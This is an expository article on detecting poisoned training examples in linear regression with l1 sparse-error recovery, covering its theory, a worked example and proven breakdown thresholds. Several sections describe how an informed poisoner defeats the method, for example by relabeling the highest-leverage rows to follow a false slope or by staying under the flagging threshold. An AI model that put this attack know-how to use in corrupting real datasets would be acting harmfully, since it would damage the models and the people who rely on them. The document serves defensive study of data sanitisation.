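# Finding poisoned training examples with l1 sparse-error recovery, and how an adversarial poisoner defeats it

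## Poisoned rows as a sparse error vector

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker inserts or alters some of a machine-learning model's training examples to corrupt the trained model's predictions. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, dates the first known case to 2006, when researchers misled a program that generated signatures for computer worms. Some attacks make the model worse at everything. Others change its answers on a few chosen inputs, or plant a backdoor so that the model misbehaves only when an input contains a particular trigger. The attacker may need to control very little of the data and may not need inside access. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned training sets, cites work by Carlini and colleagues showing that someone could have controlled 0.01% of a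 web-scale image collection such as LAION-400M by buying expired domains that the collection linked to.

When a few examples among very many are bad, statisticians and coding theorists write the observed data as clean data plus a vector of errors, which they assume is sparse, meaning that nearly all of its entries are zero. Under the right conditions, l1 minimisation recovers this vector by finding the explanation of the data whose errors have the smallest sum of absolute values. The positions of the nonzero entries then show which examples are bad.

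Identifying poisoned rows is a different task from training a model that tolerates them. *Provable Training Set Debugging for Linear Regression* (Zhang, Zhu and Loh, 2021) gives the example of a company that learns from users' movie ratings, and a competitor that hires some users to submit malicious ones. The company could switch to a training method that bad ratings barely affect, but the hired users would remain. In the long run, the company does better to identify them and stop them from rating. Vassilev and colleagues likewise list two separate defences: data sanitisation, which removes suspect examples before training, and robust training, which changes the learning algorithm so that such examples do less harm.

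Estimating the model well doesn't guarantee identifying the outliers correctly. She and Owen (2010), in *Outlier Detection Using Nonconvex Penalized Regression*, point out that even an analyst who knew the true model exactly would misidentify some outliers, because good examples carry ordinary noise and some bad ones carry errors no larger than that. Once all the gross errors have been found, however, fitting a decent model to the remaining examples is routine.

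### One extra unknown for every row

The idea is simplest to write down for linear regression. Each of the n training examples is a row with p numerical features, collected in a vector x_i, and a label y_i. In the model, each label is a weighted sum of the row's features plus random noise of typical size σ, so y_i = x_iᵀβ* + noise, where β* is the unknown vector of true coefficients. Stacking the rows gives a matrix X of features and a vector y of labels. A fitting method produces an estimate β of β*, and the residual of row i is its label minus the predicted label, r_i = y_i − x_iᵀβ. Ordinary least squares chooses the β with the smallest sum of squared residuals.

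Fitting the model and looking for large residuals can miss poisoned rows, because those rows also influence the fit. Least squares turns the labels y into the predictions Hy, where H = X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ. The i-th diagonal entry of H, written h_i, is the leverage of row i, and it measures how much the row's label affects its own prediction. If someone adds 10 to the label of row i, the prediction for that row rises by 10h_i, so its residual changes by only 10(1 − h_i). Leverage lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the features alone. A row with unusual features can have leverage close to 1, in which case the prediction nearly matches its label, even a poisoned one, and the residual is close to zero.

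Several bad rows are harder to detect than one because together they can shift the fit enough to make bad rows look normal, which is called masking, or good rows look bad, which is called swamping. The classical remedy is to leave out one suspect row, refit, and check how badly the new fit predicts it. She and Owen explain that this works for a single outlier but can fail for a group, because the other outliers remain in the data and still distort the fit.

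Their way round this starts from the test for a single suspect. To test row i, a statistician can add one extra coefficient to the regression that applies to row i only, and ask whether it differs from zero. Nobody knows in advance which row to suspect, so every row gets a coefficient of its own:

y = Xβ* + γ* + noise.

This is the mean-shift model, in which the entry γ*_i is nonzero exactly when row i is bad. T is the set of bad rows, t is their number, and ε = t/n is the bad fraction. She and Owen credit earlier versions of the formulation to Gannaz and to McCann and Welsch.

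Although γ* shifts the labels, the model also covers rows with wrong features. *Robust Estimation of Regression Models with Potentially Endogenous Outliers* (Gao and Moon, 2024) shows this for measurement error. If a row's recorded features equal the true features plus a vector a, the equation still holds for the recorded features, with a shift of −aᵀβ* in the label. The error now depends on the features, which causes much of the trouble with deliberate poisoning.

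The model has n + p unknowns but only n labels, so we also assume that γ is sparse. Without this assumption, one could set β = 0 and γ = y, which fits the data perfectly and flags every row with a nonzero label as poisoned.

### Why l1, and how the fit works

The most direct way to use sparsity is to look for the explanation with the fewest bad rows. *Decoding by Linear Programming* (Candes and Tao, 2004) studies the noiseless version of this problem, where a channel corrupts some entries of a transmitted message. Finding the error vector with the fewest nonzero entries is NP-hard in general, and the only known way to be sure of the answer is essentially to try every subset of rows. If 10 of 1,000 rows are bad, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ subsets to try. Modern integer-programming software does better than brute force, but according to Gao and Moon, it can prove its answer is optimal only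 for datasets of up to hundreds of rows.

Candes and Tao replace the count of nonzero errors with the sum of their absolute values, the l1 norm ‖γ‖₁ = Σ|γ_i|. This makes the problem convex, so any local minimum is global, and ordinary linear-programming software solves it quickly. The problem is also equivalent to l1 regression, or least absolute deviations. Any candidate β implies an error vector y − Xβ, so the β that minimises Σ|y_i − x_iᵀβ| gives the error vector with the smallest l1 norm consistent with the data. Whether this is also the sparsest error vector depends on X and on the errors.

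Real labels are noisy, and then nearly every residual of an l1 regression is nonzero, so reading off the nonzero ones would condemn almost the whole dataset. The noisy version therefore fits β and γ together and leaves some slack:

minimise ½‖y − Xβ − γ‖² + λ‖γ‖₁ over β and γ.

The first term is the usual squared error after subtracting the shift γ_i from each row. The second adds a penalty of λ for every unit of shift. From here on, "l1 recovery" means flagging the rows whose fitted γ_i is not zero.

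She and Owen solve the problem by alternating two easy steps.

1. Hold γ fixed and regress the adjusted labels y − γ on X by ordinary least squares. This gives β.
2. Hold β fixed, compute the residuals r_i, and choose the best γ_i for each row separately.

The second step has a closed form. For a row with residual r, moving γ_i slightly from zero towards r reduces the squared-error term at a rate of |r| and increases the penalty at a rate of λ. If |r| ≤ λ, the best γ_i is therefore exactly zero. If |r| > λ, the objective keeps falling until the remaining residual has magnitude λ, so the best γ_i is r − λ for a positive residual and r + λ for a negative one. This rule is called soft thresholding. The starting point hardly matters because the objective is convex. After one matrix factorisation at the start, each round takes on the order of np operations.

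The exact zeros come from the absolute value in the penalty. *Robust Data Fusion via Subsampling* (2025) analyzes a squared penalty, γ_i², instead. The best shift is then r/(1 + λ), which shrinks every residual by the same proportion and sets none to zero, so it doesn't identify any rows as poisoned. The loss on β remains a multiple of the squared error, so the fitted coefficients are those of plain least squares, with no protection against poisoned rows.

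Substituting the soft-thresholding rule back into the objective removes γ and leaves an objective in β alone. A row with |r| ≤ λ contributes ½r². A row with |r| > λ contributes ½λ² for the leftover residual and λ(|r| − λ) for the shift, for a total of λ|r| − ½λ². This is the Huber loss, which Peter Huber introduced in 1964. It is squared for small residuals and linear for large ones. The β from l1 recovery is therefore Huber's estimate, and the method flags a row when |r| > λ. Gannaz (2006), in *Robust Estimation and Wavelet Thresholding in Partial Linear Models*, proved the equivalence in a setting where the "outliers" were the wavelet coefficients of an unknown curve, and She and Owen extended it to the case where the noise level is also unknown. *High Dimensional Robust M-Estimation* (2013) describes the same result in terms of γ, as one problem that finds the outliers and another that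 is a least-squares fit to labels with the outliers removed. The solution to either problem determines the solution to the other.

Soft thresholding only partly removes a flagged row. It subtracts r − λ from a residual r, leaving a residual of size λ, so the row still influences the fit. Gao and Moon trace the bias of l1 methods to this when errors are correlated with features. Because l1 recovery is equivalent to Huber's estimate, it also has the same weaknesses, and She and Owen stress that Huber's method handles high-leverage rows poorly.

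Eliminating β instead of γ shows why. Multiplying the mean-shift model by I − H removes the Xβ* term and leaves (I − H)y = (I − H)γ* + noise. Estimating γ* is then a standard lasso problem, meaning least squares with an l1 penalty on the coefficients, where the coefficients are the errors. The column of I − H that multiplies γ_i has length √(1 − h_i), so an error on a high-leverage row has little effect on (I − H)y, the data the method uses to find it. She and Owen partly compensate by giving each row its own threshold, λ√(1 − h_i).

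That leaves the choice of λ. A large value flags few rows, a small value flags many, and as λ shrinks to zero the fit turns into pure l1 regression. A classical benchmark is σ√(2 log n), about the size of the largest noise term one should expect among n good rows. For n = 1,000 this is 3.7σ. It requires knowing σ, which is itself hard to estimate when there are many outliers. (Papers differ in scaling. Zhang and colleagues divide the squared term by n, so in their notation the flagging threshold is nλ.)

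The same objective applies beyond tables of measurements. *Evaluating Visual Properties via Robust HodgeRank* (2014) uses it on pairwise comparisons, where each item has an unknown score and each row records one comparison of two items. The method flags a comparison when its recorded value differs from the gap between the two fitted scores by more than λ.

### Five rows by hand

A dataset has five rows with a single feature, x = 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and the model has no intercept. The labels follow y = 2x, except that row 3 has y = 16 instead of 6. The true error vector is (0, 0, 10, 0, 0).

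Least squares gives a slope of Σxy/Σx² = 140/55, or about 2.55. Row 3 has leverage 9/55, so its error of 10 raises its own fitted value by 1.64 and leaves a residual of 8.36. The changed slope also gives the four good rows residuals of −0.55, −1.09, −2.18 and −2.73, even though they contain no error.

Pure l1 regression does better, recovering the coefficient, the bad row and the exact size of the error. At slope 2, the only nonzero residual is 10, on row 3. Raising the slope by a small amount d reduces that residual by 3d but increases the absolute residuals on the other four rows by a total of (1 + 2 + 4 + 5)d = 12d. Lowering the slope increases all five. Slope 2 therefore minimizes the sum of absolute residuals.

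The answer depends only on the comparison of 12 with 3, which involves only the features, so raising the error on row 3 to a million would not change it. But if the feature of row 3 were larger than 12, the line would pass through the bad row and leave the residuals on the good ones. A poisoner who can write features could arrange this with a single row.

Now run the alternating algorithm with λ = 1, starting from γ = 0.

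| Round | Slope | Rows flagged | Fitted γ for row 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.545 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 7.36 |
| 2 | 2.390 | 3, 4, 5 | 7.83 |
| 3 | 2.246 | 3, 5 | 8.26 |
| 4 | 2.115 | 3 | 8.65 |
| Limit | 2.065 | 3 | 8.80 |

The first round wrongly flags three good rows, an error called swamping. As the shift on row 3 absorbs more of the error, the slope falls and the good rows drop off the list one by one. The final slope is 2 + 3λ/46, which is slightly too high because row 3 keeps a residual of 1 that still pulls the slope up. Even so, the list correctly identifies row 3 alone, and in this example it does so for every λ between 0 and 8.36.

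This example favors the method because it has only one bad row, with moderate leverage, and no noise. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) includes a similar comparison, with a few outliers around a line, in which the l1 and Huber fits are almost identical. Such examples are a fair guide to how these methods handle accidental errors, but much less so for errors that somebody designed.

### Who chooses the errors

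Every guarantee for l1 recovery depends on an assumption about where γ* comes from, and the word "adversarial" can mean very different things in different papers. Most of these assumptions describe one of four kinds of corruption.

| Kind | What the poisoner may see | What the poisoner may change |
|---|---|---|
| Random corruption | Nothing: chance picks the rows, signs and sizes | Labels |
| Oblivious poisoner | Nothing that depends on the features | Labels, by any amount |
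| Label-adaptive poisoner | The features, and in the strongest version the noise too | Labels, by any amount |
| Row-writing poisoner | Up to the whole dataset | Features and labels of the bad rows |

*Dense Error Correction via L1-Minimization* (Wright and Ma, 2008) proves recovery for "almost all" patterns of error positions and signs. This guarantee applies to random corruption. Rare patterns that prevent recovery may exist, and although random corruption is unlikely to produce one, a poisoner might search for one. *Exact recoverability from dense corrupted observations via L1 minimization* (2011) draws the error positions at random but does not restrict the errors' signs or sizes, so it falls between the random and oblivious cases.

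In *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response*, Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2026) rank several such models, calling one weaker than another if the other allows everything it allows. Oblivious label errors are weaker than label errors that may depend on the features, which are weaker than Huber's contamination model, where a fraction ε of the rows can have any features and any labels. They also remark that the oblivious model has rather limited implications in practice. That seems right for poisoning, since the hired movie-raters know which film they are rating and can choose their ratings accordingly.

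When the poisoner can write rows, it also matters when they see the data. *RobustLDS* (2026), a paper on learning dynamical systems from corrupted data, distinguishes an adversary who must choose the rows before seeing the data, but can read it before filling in the corrupted values, from one who reads all the data before choosing the rows. The second is the "strong contamination" model. An attacker may separately know the defence. Vassilev and colleagues use "white-box" only for attackers with full knowledge of the system, including those who know which mitigations are in place. Such an attacker can know the value of λ and stay just under it.

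The mean-shift model fits clean-label attacks badly. In these attacks, the poisoner alters the features and leaves the label alone. *SAGE* notes that each poisoned example remains consistent with its label, so it passes inspections that would immediately catch a flipped label. If the label does agree with the altered features, γ*_i is close to zero, and an l1 penalty has almost no error to find even though the row is harmful.

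In such cases, and for neural networks generally, there is no fixed X and β* to subtract, but l1 minimisation can be used to estimate a different unknown, the influence of each row on some behaviour of the trained model. One trains many models on random subsets of the data, records the behaviour of each, and regresses that behaviour on indicators of which rows each subset contained, with an l1 penalty. If only a few rows drive the behaviour, the vector of influences is sparse and the regression can identify those rows. A row with a large influence is not necessarily bad, since it may just be the only good example of its kind.

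## Proofs on how many labels can be wrong

The sharpest proofs cover data in which every feature is correct and the good labels carry no noise, so that y = Xβ* + γ*. With the right coefficients, each good row has a residual of zero and each bad row has a residual equal to its error, so finding those coefficients also identifies the bad rows.

No method can reliably identify the wrong labels once they make up half of the rows. If the labels on half of the rows follow one model exactly and the labels on the other half follow another, either half could be the poisoned one, and there is no way to tell from the data which one it is. How close l1 gets to this limit depends mostly on what the poisoner knows when choosing the errors.

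### The first guarantee for l1

Candes and Tao multiply the labels by a matrix F that removes the features, such as I − H, and recover the sparse error vector γ* from what remains, Fγ*. If two different sparse error vectors gave the same result, no method could tell them apart. They therefore require F to nearly preserve the length of every sufficiently sparse vector, a property called restricted isometry. To handle S bad rows, their theorem requires this for vectors with up to 3S nonzero entries. l1 minimization then finds γ* exactly, whatever the positions, signs and sizes of the errors.

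Random Gaussian features have the property with overwhelming probability, but the proof only covers tiny values of S. It allows 3.6 bad rows in 10,000 with four rows per feature, and 2.3 in 10,000 with two. For a dataset of 10,000 rows and 2,500 features, that means three bad rows. In Candes and Tao's simulations, l1 still recovered everything with about 34% of the labels corrupted at four rows per feature, and about 17% at two. They rightly called their constants "overly pessimistic". But a sharper condition shows that the simulations were too optimistic as a guide to poisoning.

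### The half-weight condition

Suppose the fit moves from β* to β* + z. Each good row had a residual of zero and now has one of size |x_i·z|. On a bad row, the absolute residual can fall by at most |x_i·z|. The move therefore raises the l1 total whenever the good rows have the larger sum of |x_i·z|. So l1 recovers β* from every possible error on every set T of t rows if

Σ_{i in T} |x_i·z| < ½ Σ_{all i} |x_i·z| for every direction z ≠ 0 and every such T.

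The condition is also necessary. If some set T holds at least half of the total in some direction z, a poisoner can add x_i·z to the label of each row in T. The false model β* + z then fits those rows perfectly, and its l1 total is no larger than the true model's. Wang, Xu and Tang (2010) take this equivalence from earlier work and build their thresholds on it in *The Limits of Error Correction with lp Decoding*.

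The weight of row i in direction z is |x_i·z|, which is how far the row's prediction moves when the coefficients move by z. Rows with unusual features have more weight. As in the five-row example, the size of the errors doesn't matter.

This is a worst case over all error patterns. For one given pattern the requirement is weaker, and it is easiest to see with a single feature. Change the true slope by a small amount d. The good rows add |d| Σ|x_i| to the total. A bad row with error γ_i changes it by −d·sign(γ_i)·x_i, which may help or hurt. The total rises for both signs of d, and the true slope survives, if

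|Σ_{bad} sign(γ_i) x_i| < Σ_{good} |x_i|.

In the five-row example, this inequality was 3 < 12. Its left side is the net pull of the bad rows, whose pulls can cancel one another. Checking small changes is enough because the objective is convex.

Candes and Tao prove the many-feature version differently, by looking for a number u_i for each row that equals the sign of the error on bad rows, lies strictly between −1 and 1 on good rows, and satisfies Σ u_i x_i = 0. If such numbers exist and the columns of F for the bad rows are linearly independent, the good rows can more than balance the pull of the bad ones, and l1 recovers γ*.

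### Chance and malice with Gaussian features

Let the single feature be standard Gaussian, so that |x_i| averages √(2/π), or about 0.80. Suppose first that the bad rows and the signs of their errors are chosen before anyone sees the features. Each term sign(γ_i)x_i is then equally likely to be positive or negative, so the pulls mostly cancel. If 9,000 of 10,000 rows are bad, their net pull is typically around √9,000 ≈ 95, while the values of |x_i| for the 1,000 good rows sum to about 800. l1 therefore finds the right slope and correctly flags the 9,000 bad rows. With enough rows, it does so at any bad fraction below 1.

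The results of Wright and Ma and of *Exact recoverability from dense corrupted observations via L1 minimization*, which allow nearly all labels to be wrong, rely on this cancellation. In *The Price of Privacy and the Limits of LP Decoding*, Dwork, McSherry and Talwar (2007) prove a version for many Gaussian features, in which each error on a bad row comes from a symmetric distribution. They were studying privacy, so the rows are queries to a confidential database, the coefficients are its secret entries, and the wrong labels are false answers that the curator gives to protect those entries.

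If the model has an intercept, errors that all have the same sign no longer cancel. The intercept's feature equals 1 on every row, so these errors all pull it in the same direction, and l1 can fail as soon as the bad rows outnumber the good. Near-total corruption is harmless only when the errors have no systematic direction that the model can fit.

A poisoner may see the features before choosing the labels but be unable to choose which rows to corrupt, for example after taking over a random sample of user accounts. This poisoner can match the sign of every error to the sign of x_i, so that all the pulls add up. The bad rows then pull with about 0.80t against 0.80(n − t) from the clean rows, so l1 fails once t exceeds n/2. Dwork and colleagues prove that l1 works at every fraction of bad rows below one half.

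A poisoner who can also choose the rows will take those with the largest |x_i|. If the x_i are Gaussian, the rows with |x_i| > c contribute a share e^(−c²/2) of the sum of all |x_i|. This share is one half at c = √(2 ln 2) ≈ 1.177, and 23.9% of the rows lie beyond that point. Their average |x_i| is 1.67, against 0.52 for the rest, so each counts about as much as three of the other rows.

| Settled before anyone sees the features | Chosen with the features in view | Largest bad fraction l1 tolerates |
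|---|---|---|
| Rows and signs | Sizes | 1 |
| Rows | Signs and sizes | 0.5 |
| Nothing | Rows, signs and sizes | 0.239 |

The thresholds in the table also hold for many Gaussian features, given enough rows per feature, because the values x_i·z are Gaussian in every direction z. The 0.239 case is harder to prove because the poisoner can search all directions for the weakest one. Dwork and colleagues cover the unit sphere with a finite set of test directions. The number of test directions grows exponentially with p, but the chance that a given one violates the half-weight condition shrinks exponentially with n, so with enough rows per feature the condition is likely to hold in all of them at once. Their proof requires roughly 2π/(0.239 − ε)³ rows per feature, where ε is the bad fraction, or about 6,300 when ε is 13.9%. Karmalkar and Price (2019), in *Compressed Sensing with Adversarial Sparse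 Noise via L1 Regression*, reduced this growth from the inverse cube of the gap 0.239 − ε to the inverse square.

With fewer rows per feature, even chance errors do damage sooner. Oymak and Tropp (2015), in *Universality Laws for Randomized Dimension Reduction, with Applications*, give the exact threshold for errors that don't depend on the features. It is the bad fraction s at which ψ(s) = 1 − p/n, where

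ψ(s) = min over τ ≥ 0 of { s(1 + τ²) + (1 − s)·E[max(|g| − τ, 0)²] }

and g is a standard Gaussian variable. Solving this gives about 19% for two rows per feature, 40% for four and 61% for ten. The simulations by Candes and Tao, at 17% and 34%, sit just under the first two values. That also explains how 34% could succeed when 0.239 is a proved limit. As Dwork and colleagues suspected, nobody had chosen the simulated errors with the features in view, so the simulations measured resistance to chance.

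A related decoding problem has a similar gap. *Sharp recovery bounds for convex demixing, with applications* (McCoy and Tropp, 2014) analyzes a method for recovering a message of plus and minus ones after it is sent through a random rotation and some of the received values are corrupted. The method tolerates a corrupted fraction of about 0.19 when the corruption is independent of the rotation, but the paper guarantees recovery from every possible corruption only up to about 0.018. The second figure is a lower bound on what the method can withstand, so the true gap may be smaller than tenfold.

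### When l1 flags the clean majority

Dwork and colleagues show that a poisoner who can corrupt more than a fraction 0.239 of the labels can pick any false model β′ and make l1 return it. The poisoner computes how far the predictions of β′ and β* differ on each row, then relabels the rows where they differ most to agree with β′.

For example, suppose a dataset has 1,000 rows with one Gaussian feature and a true slope of 2. The poisoner relabels the 300 rows with the largest |x_i| to follow a slope of 5. At the true slope, only the poisoned rows have nonzero residuals, and their absolute values sum to about 3 × 466 ≈ 1,399. At the false slope, the nonzero residuals come from the clean rows and sum to about 3 × 332 ≈ 995. l1 regression minimizes this sum, so it returns a slope of 5 and flags all 700 clean rows and none of the 300 poisoned ones. The false slope would still have the smaller sum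 if it were a million instead of 5, so the estimate can be arbitrarily far from the truth.

The poisoner can do this without knowing the defence and with almost no calculation. Karmalkar and Price tested the case where the false slope is zero. They set the true slope to 100, drew 1,000 rows, and replaced the largest labels with 0. l1 regression stopped recovering the slope when about 0.239 of the labels were corrupted, as the proof predicts. A sensor that returns zero whenever a reading is too high would produce this worst case by accident.

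A list that flags 70% of the data looks wrong, and in noiseless data the length of the list can be a safeguard. Suppose that t of the n rows are bad, with t less than n/2, and that any p rows determine the coefficients, as with Gaussian features. A false model can fit every bad row exactly, but it can fit at most p − 1 good rows, because a model that fits p good rows must be the true one. A wrong fit therefore flags at least n − t − p + 1 rows, which is roughly half the dataset or more. If the list contains well below half the rows, both the fit and the list are correct.

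The safeguard depends on most labels being clean. If chance has corrupted 70% of the labels, l1 flags exactly those rows. In the attack above, l1 also flags 70% of the rows, but all of them are clean. An analyst can't distinguish the two cases from the flagged fraction alone, and inverting the list would be correct under the attack but badly wrong under random corruption.

The number of wrong labels that l1 can tolerate also depends on the features, and it is lower for ordinary data than for Gaussian data. In the movie-ratings example, suppose the model has one coefficient per film. If a film has 20 ratings and the competitor controls 11 of them, the half-weight condition fails in the direction of that film's coefficient. With the other coefficients correct, l1 sets this one to the median of the 20 labels. The 11 hired raters can therefore agree on a false value and make the method flag the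 nine genuine ratings. Nine flags among a million rows look like typical sparse corruption. Even if only 0.001% of all labels are bad, the poisoner can corrupt a coefficient that few rows inform by concentrating the bad labels on those rows.

Noise weakens the warning further, because a poisoner can aim for a false model so close to the true one that the clean rows' residuals stay below the flagging threshold λ.

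### Small noise and features that are not Gaussian

The estimate of β degrades gently when the good labels carry small errors. Let d_i be the noise on row i. If z is the error in the fitted coefficients, then comparing the l1 totals at the fitted and true models gives

Σ_{good} |x_i·z| − Σ_{bad} |x_i·z| ≤ 2 Σ_{good} |d_i|.

When ε is below 0.239, the left side is at least a constant times (0.239 − ε)·n·‖z‖. Karmalkar and Price conclude that the coefficient error is at most a constant times the average |d_i|, divided by 0.239 − ε. Dwork and colleagues had a similar bound, but it used the largest noise term instead of the average, so it is much worse if a few good rows are very noisy.

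Neither bound assumes that the noise is random, so the poisoner may choose it too. As a result, the bounds don't shrink as the dataset grows. Karmalkar and Price show that this is unavoidable for l1 regression under such noise, because even without any gross errors, carefully chosen small errors can shift the coefficients by an amount proportional to the average size of those errors. When the noise is Gaussian and no one is attacking, l1 needs about 56% more rows than least squares for the same accuracy.

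Candès and Randall (2006), in *Highly Robust Error Correction by Convex Programming*, compare l1 methods with an ideal in which no gross errors occurred. In tests with two rows per feature, the methods could correct gross errors in 15% of the rows, with a mean squared error nearly always less than three times the ideal. The linear-programming version allows each row a slack of σ√(2 log n)·√(1 − h_i), the same leverage adjustment that She and Owen later used. Candès and Randall also found that l1 underestimates the gross errors, as soft thresholding would suggest. To correct this, they used l1 only to select the suspect rows, then refit by least squares with a free error on each of those rows. Their theorems cover the accuracy of the coefficients, not of the list of suspect rows.

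The shape of the feature distribution also matters, but only against an informed poisoner. When the errors don't depend on the features, Oymak and Tropp prove that the threshold is the same for all random features whose entries are independent, symmetric, equal in variance and not too heavy-tailed. In their simulation, features were zero 80% of the time and ±1 otherwise, and the results followed the predicted curve.

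For a poisoner who sees the ±1 features before choosing the errors, Dwork and colleagues prove that the threshold is positive but lower than 0.239. To see why it is lower, let z put equal weight on six features and none on the rest. The sum of six random signs has absolute value 4 or 6 on 7 rows in 32, and those rows contribute exactly half of the total absolute value over all rows. A poisoner who controls slightly more than 21.9% of the rows can therefore defeat l1 in this direction. Such weak directions involve only a few coefficients. In the privacy setting, where every coefficient is 0 or 1, Dwork and colleagues show that rounding the l1 solution gets all but a constant number of coefficients right at any error rate up to 0.239.

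### Getting past 0.239

When Karmalkar and Price published their analysis, rival methods had much lower proved limits. Iterative hard thresholding methods fit by least squares, set aside the rows with the largest errors, refit, and repeat. Without noise, their best guarantee allowed 1/65 of the labels to be bad, or about 1.5%. A version that handled Gaussian noise had a proved limit of 0.01%, and only for errors that don't depend on the features. For a convex method that penalises β and γ together, the proved limit was an unspecified constant, which Karmalkar and Price put below 1% if one follows the proof naively.

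The 0.239 is the actual breaking point, while these figures are only what has been proven. In the test with zeroed labels, hard thresholding kept working well past 1/65, though it failed before l1 did. *A Novel Framework for Improving the Breakdown Point of Robust Regression Algorithms* (2023) describes another way to gain robustness, by adding prior information about the coefficients, but this introduces some bias.

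In theory, minimising the sum of |r_i|^q for some q between 0 and 1, instead of the sum of |r_i|, raises the threshold. (The literature calls this lp decoding, but p is the number of features here, so the exponent is q.) The half-weight condition has the same form, with |x_i·z|^q as the weight of each row. A small exponent evens out the weights, so a poisoner gains less from picking rows with extreme features. Wang and colleagues prove that the threshold for Gaussian features rises steadily from 0.239 at q = 1 towards 0.5 as q approaches 0. At q = ½, the same calculation as before gives about 34%.

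Using q below 1 has two drawbacks. The first is that the objective is no longer convex, and Karmalkar and Price note that minimising it seems to be NP-hard in general, and hard even to approximate. The second is that it tolerates fewer bad labels than l1 when the rows and signs of the errors are fixed in advance and the poisoner chooses only their sizes. In that case l1 tolerates any fraction below 1, but Wang and colleagues show that the limit is 2/3 for every q below 1. With l1, a bad row pulls with the same strength however large its error, so opposing pulls cancel. With q below 1, the pull fades as the error grows. In any given direction, about half of the bad rows pull toward the false model and half pull away from it. The poisoner can make the errors in the second half so large that their pull is negligible. That leaves ε/2 of the rows pulling toward the false model against the 1 −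 ε that are clean, and the two are equal at ε = 2/3.

Karmalkar and Price left open whether any polynomial-time algorithm could withstand every bad fraction below one half. Later work on a harder problem, list-decodable regression, answers this for noiseless data with Gaussian features. In that problem, most rows may be bad, and the algorithm must return a short list of candidate models, at least one of which is close to the truth. *List-Decodable Linear Regression* (Karmalkar, Klivans and Kothari, 2019) gave the first polynomial-time algorithm for a fixed clean fraction α, assuming that the poisoner adds bad rows to a random clean sample. *List-decodable Covariance Estimation* (Ivkov and Kothari, 2022) lets the poisoner see the whole sample and replace any rows, including their features. Its algorithm returns a list that contains the true coefficients up to numerical precision.

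If more than half of the rows are clean, one can reduce the list to a single answer by checking each candidate against the data and keeping the one that fits more than half of the rows exactly. The true model passes this check, and with Gaussian features a false model can fit only the bad rows and a handful of others. The residuals of the remaining model then show which rows are bad, at any bad fraction below one half, as long as there are enough rows per feature.

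These algorithms are too slow to run on real data. For Gaussian features, the running time that Karmalkar and colleagues prove is (p/α)^O(1/α⁸). With half of the rows clean, 1/α⁸ is 256, so ten features would take on the order of 20²⁵⁶ steps even if the hidden constant in the exponent were 1. Ivkov and Kothari cite lower bounds, including those in *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for List-Decodable Linear Regression* (2021), as evidence that the exponent has to grow with 1/α. Those bounds apply to algorithms that use the data only through averages, and they are restrictive when α is small. When most rows are clean, 1/α is less than 2, so the bounds don't rule out much faster algorithms. The guarantees also require that x_i·z is seldom 0 for any direction z, and Karmalkar and colleagues prove that when most rows are bad, every algorithm needs such a condition. Features that are 0 or 1 at random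 violate it, for much the same reason that a film with 20 ratings is easy to poison.

*Online and Distribution-Free Robustness* (2020) gives a polynomial-time method that handles any contamination rate below 0.499 when the poisoned rows are chosen at random rather than by the poisoner. The method requires features of bounded length but doesn't assume a particular distribution. Its guarantee covers the accuracy of predictions on clean data, not the identification of bad rows. The same paper proves that for some feature distributions, every method that minimises a convex loss of the residuals fails, including l1 and Huber regression.

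## Proofs on naming the wrong rows in noisy data

When the good labels are noisy, knowing the right coefficients is not enough to identify the bad rows. Zhang and colleagues prove conditions under which l1 recovery still identifies them, in either of two senses. Subset recovery means every flagged row is bad, though the list may miss some bad rows. Exact recovery means the list contains all the bad rows and only those.

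The theorems use the mean-shift model and treat the dataset as fixed, so they hold no matter how the poisoner chose the errors, as long as the dataset meets their conditions. A poisoner who sees the features can try to make the dataset violate those conditions.

### Removing the coefficients

For any guess at γ, the best β is the least-squares fit to y − γ, which leaves the residuals M(y − γ), where M = I − H. l1 recovery therefore reduces to a lasso on γ alone:

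minimise ½‖My − Mγ‖² + λ‖γ‖₁ over γ.

Statisticians had already studied closely when a lasso finds the right nonzero coefficients, which here are the errors on the bad rows.

The standard proof starts from the right answer and checks that it is stable. Suppose that the fit flags exactly the bad rows, with the right signs. Soft thresholding leaves each of them a residual of size λ, so together they still pull on the coefficients. Let X_T and X_G hold the features of the bad and the good rows, let A = X_GᵀX_G, and let s be the vector of error signs. Leaving noise aside, the coefficients settle at β* + z, where

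Az = λX_Tᵀs.

The residual of each good row j then moves by x_jᵀz. If any good row's residual moves by more than λ, the method flags that row too, so the supposed answer is not a solution.

### Three conditions

The minimum eigenvalue condition requires M_TT, the block of M for the bad rows, to have only positive eigenvalues. This is true exactly when the good rows alone determine β. For a single bad row, M_TT is the number 1 − h_i, so the row's leverage h_i must be below 1.

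Mutual incoherence limits the combined pull of the bad rows on any good one. For every good row j,

Σ_{i in T} |x_jᵀA⁻¹x_i| ≤ α, for some α below 1.

Each term is the weight that good row j's label has in predicting bad row i in a least-squares fit to the good rows alone. With one feature, the sum is |x_j| Σ_{bad}|x_i| / Σ_{good}x_i². In the five-row example, row 5 is the most exposed good row, with a sum of 5 × 3/46, or about 0.33.

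The third condition sets a minimum error size G, which |γ*_i| must exceed for every row i in T. G has two parts: the noise that reaches the estimate of γ_i, and λ times the largest absolute row sum of M_TT⁻¹. With one bad row, the second part is λ/(1 − h_i), so an error on a high-leverage row must be larger to guarantee that the method catches it.

| Condition | What it prevents | Needed for |
|---|---|---|
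| Minimum eigenvalue | Bad rows that alone determine some direction of β | Subset and exact recovery |
| Mutual incoherence | Bad rows that make a good row look bad | Subset and exact recovery |
| Minimum error size | Bad rows too close to the truth to stand out | Exact recovery only |

Both results also need a large enough λ. Let R be the largest absolute residual among the good rows when least squares fits only those rows. Noise can add up to R to a good row's residual, and the leftover pull can add up to αλ. The total stays below λ if λ is more than R/(1 − α). Zhang and colleagues require twice that value to leave a margin.

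An analyst can't check these conditions directly, because they depend on T. A poisoner who sees the features can choose T to break them. With one Gaussian feature and many rows, incoherence fails once the poisoner controls the 16% of rows with the largest |x|. That is well below the 23.9% at which l1 regression fails to recover the coefficients from noiseless data.

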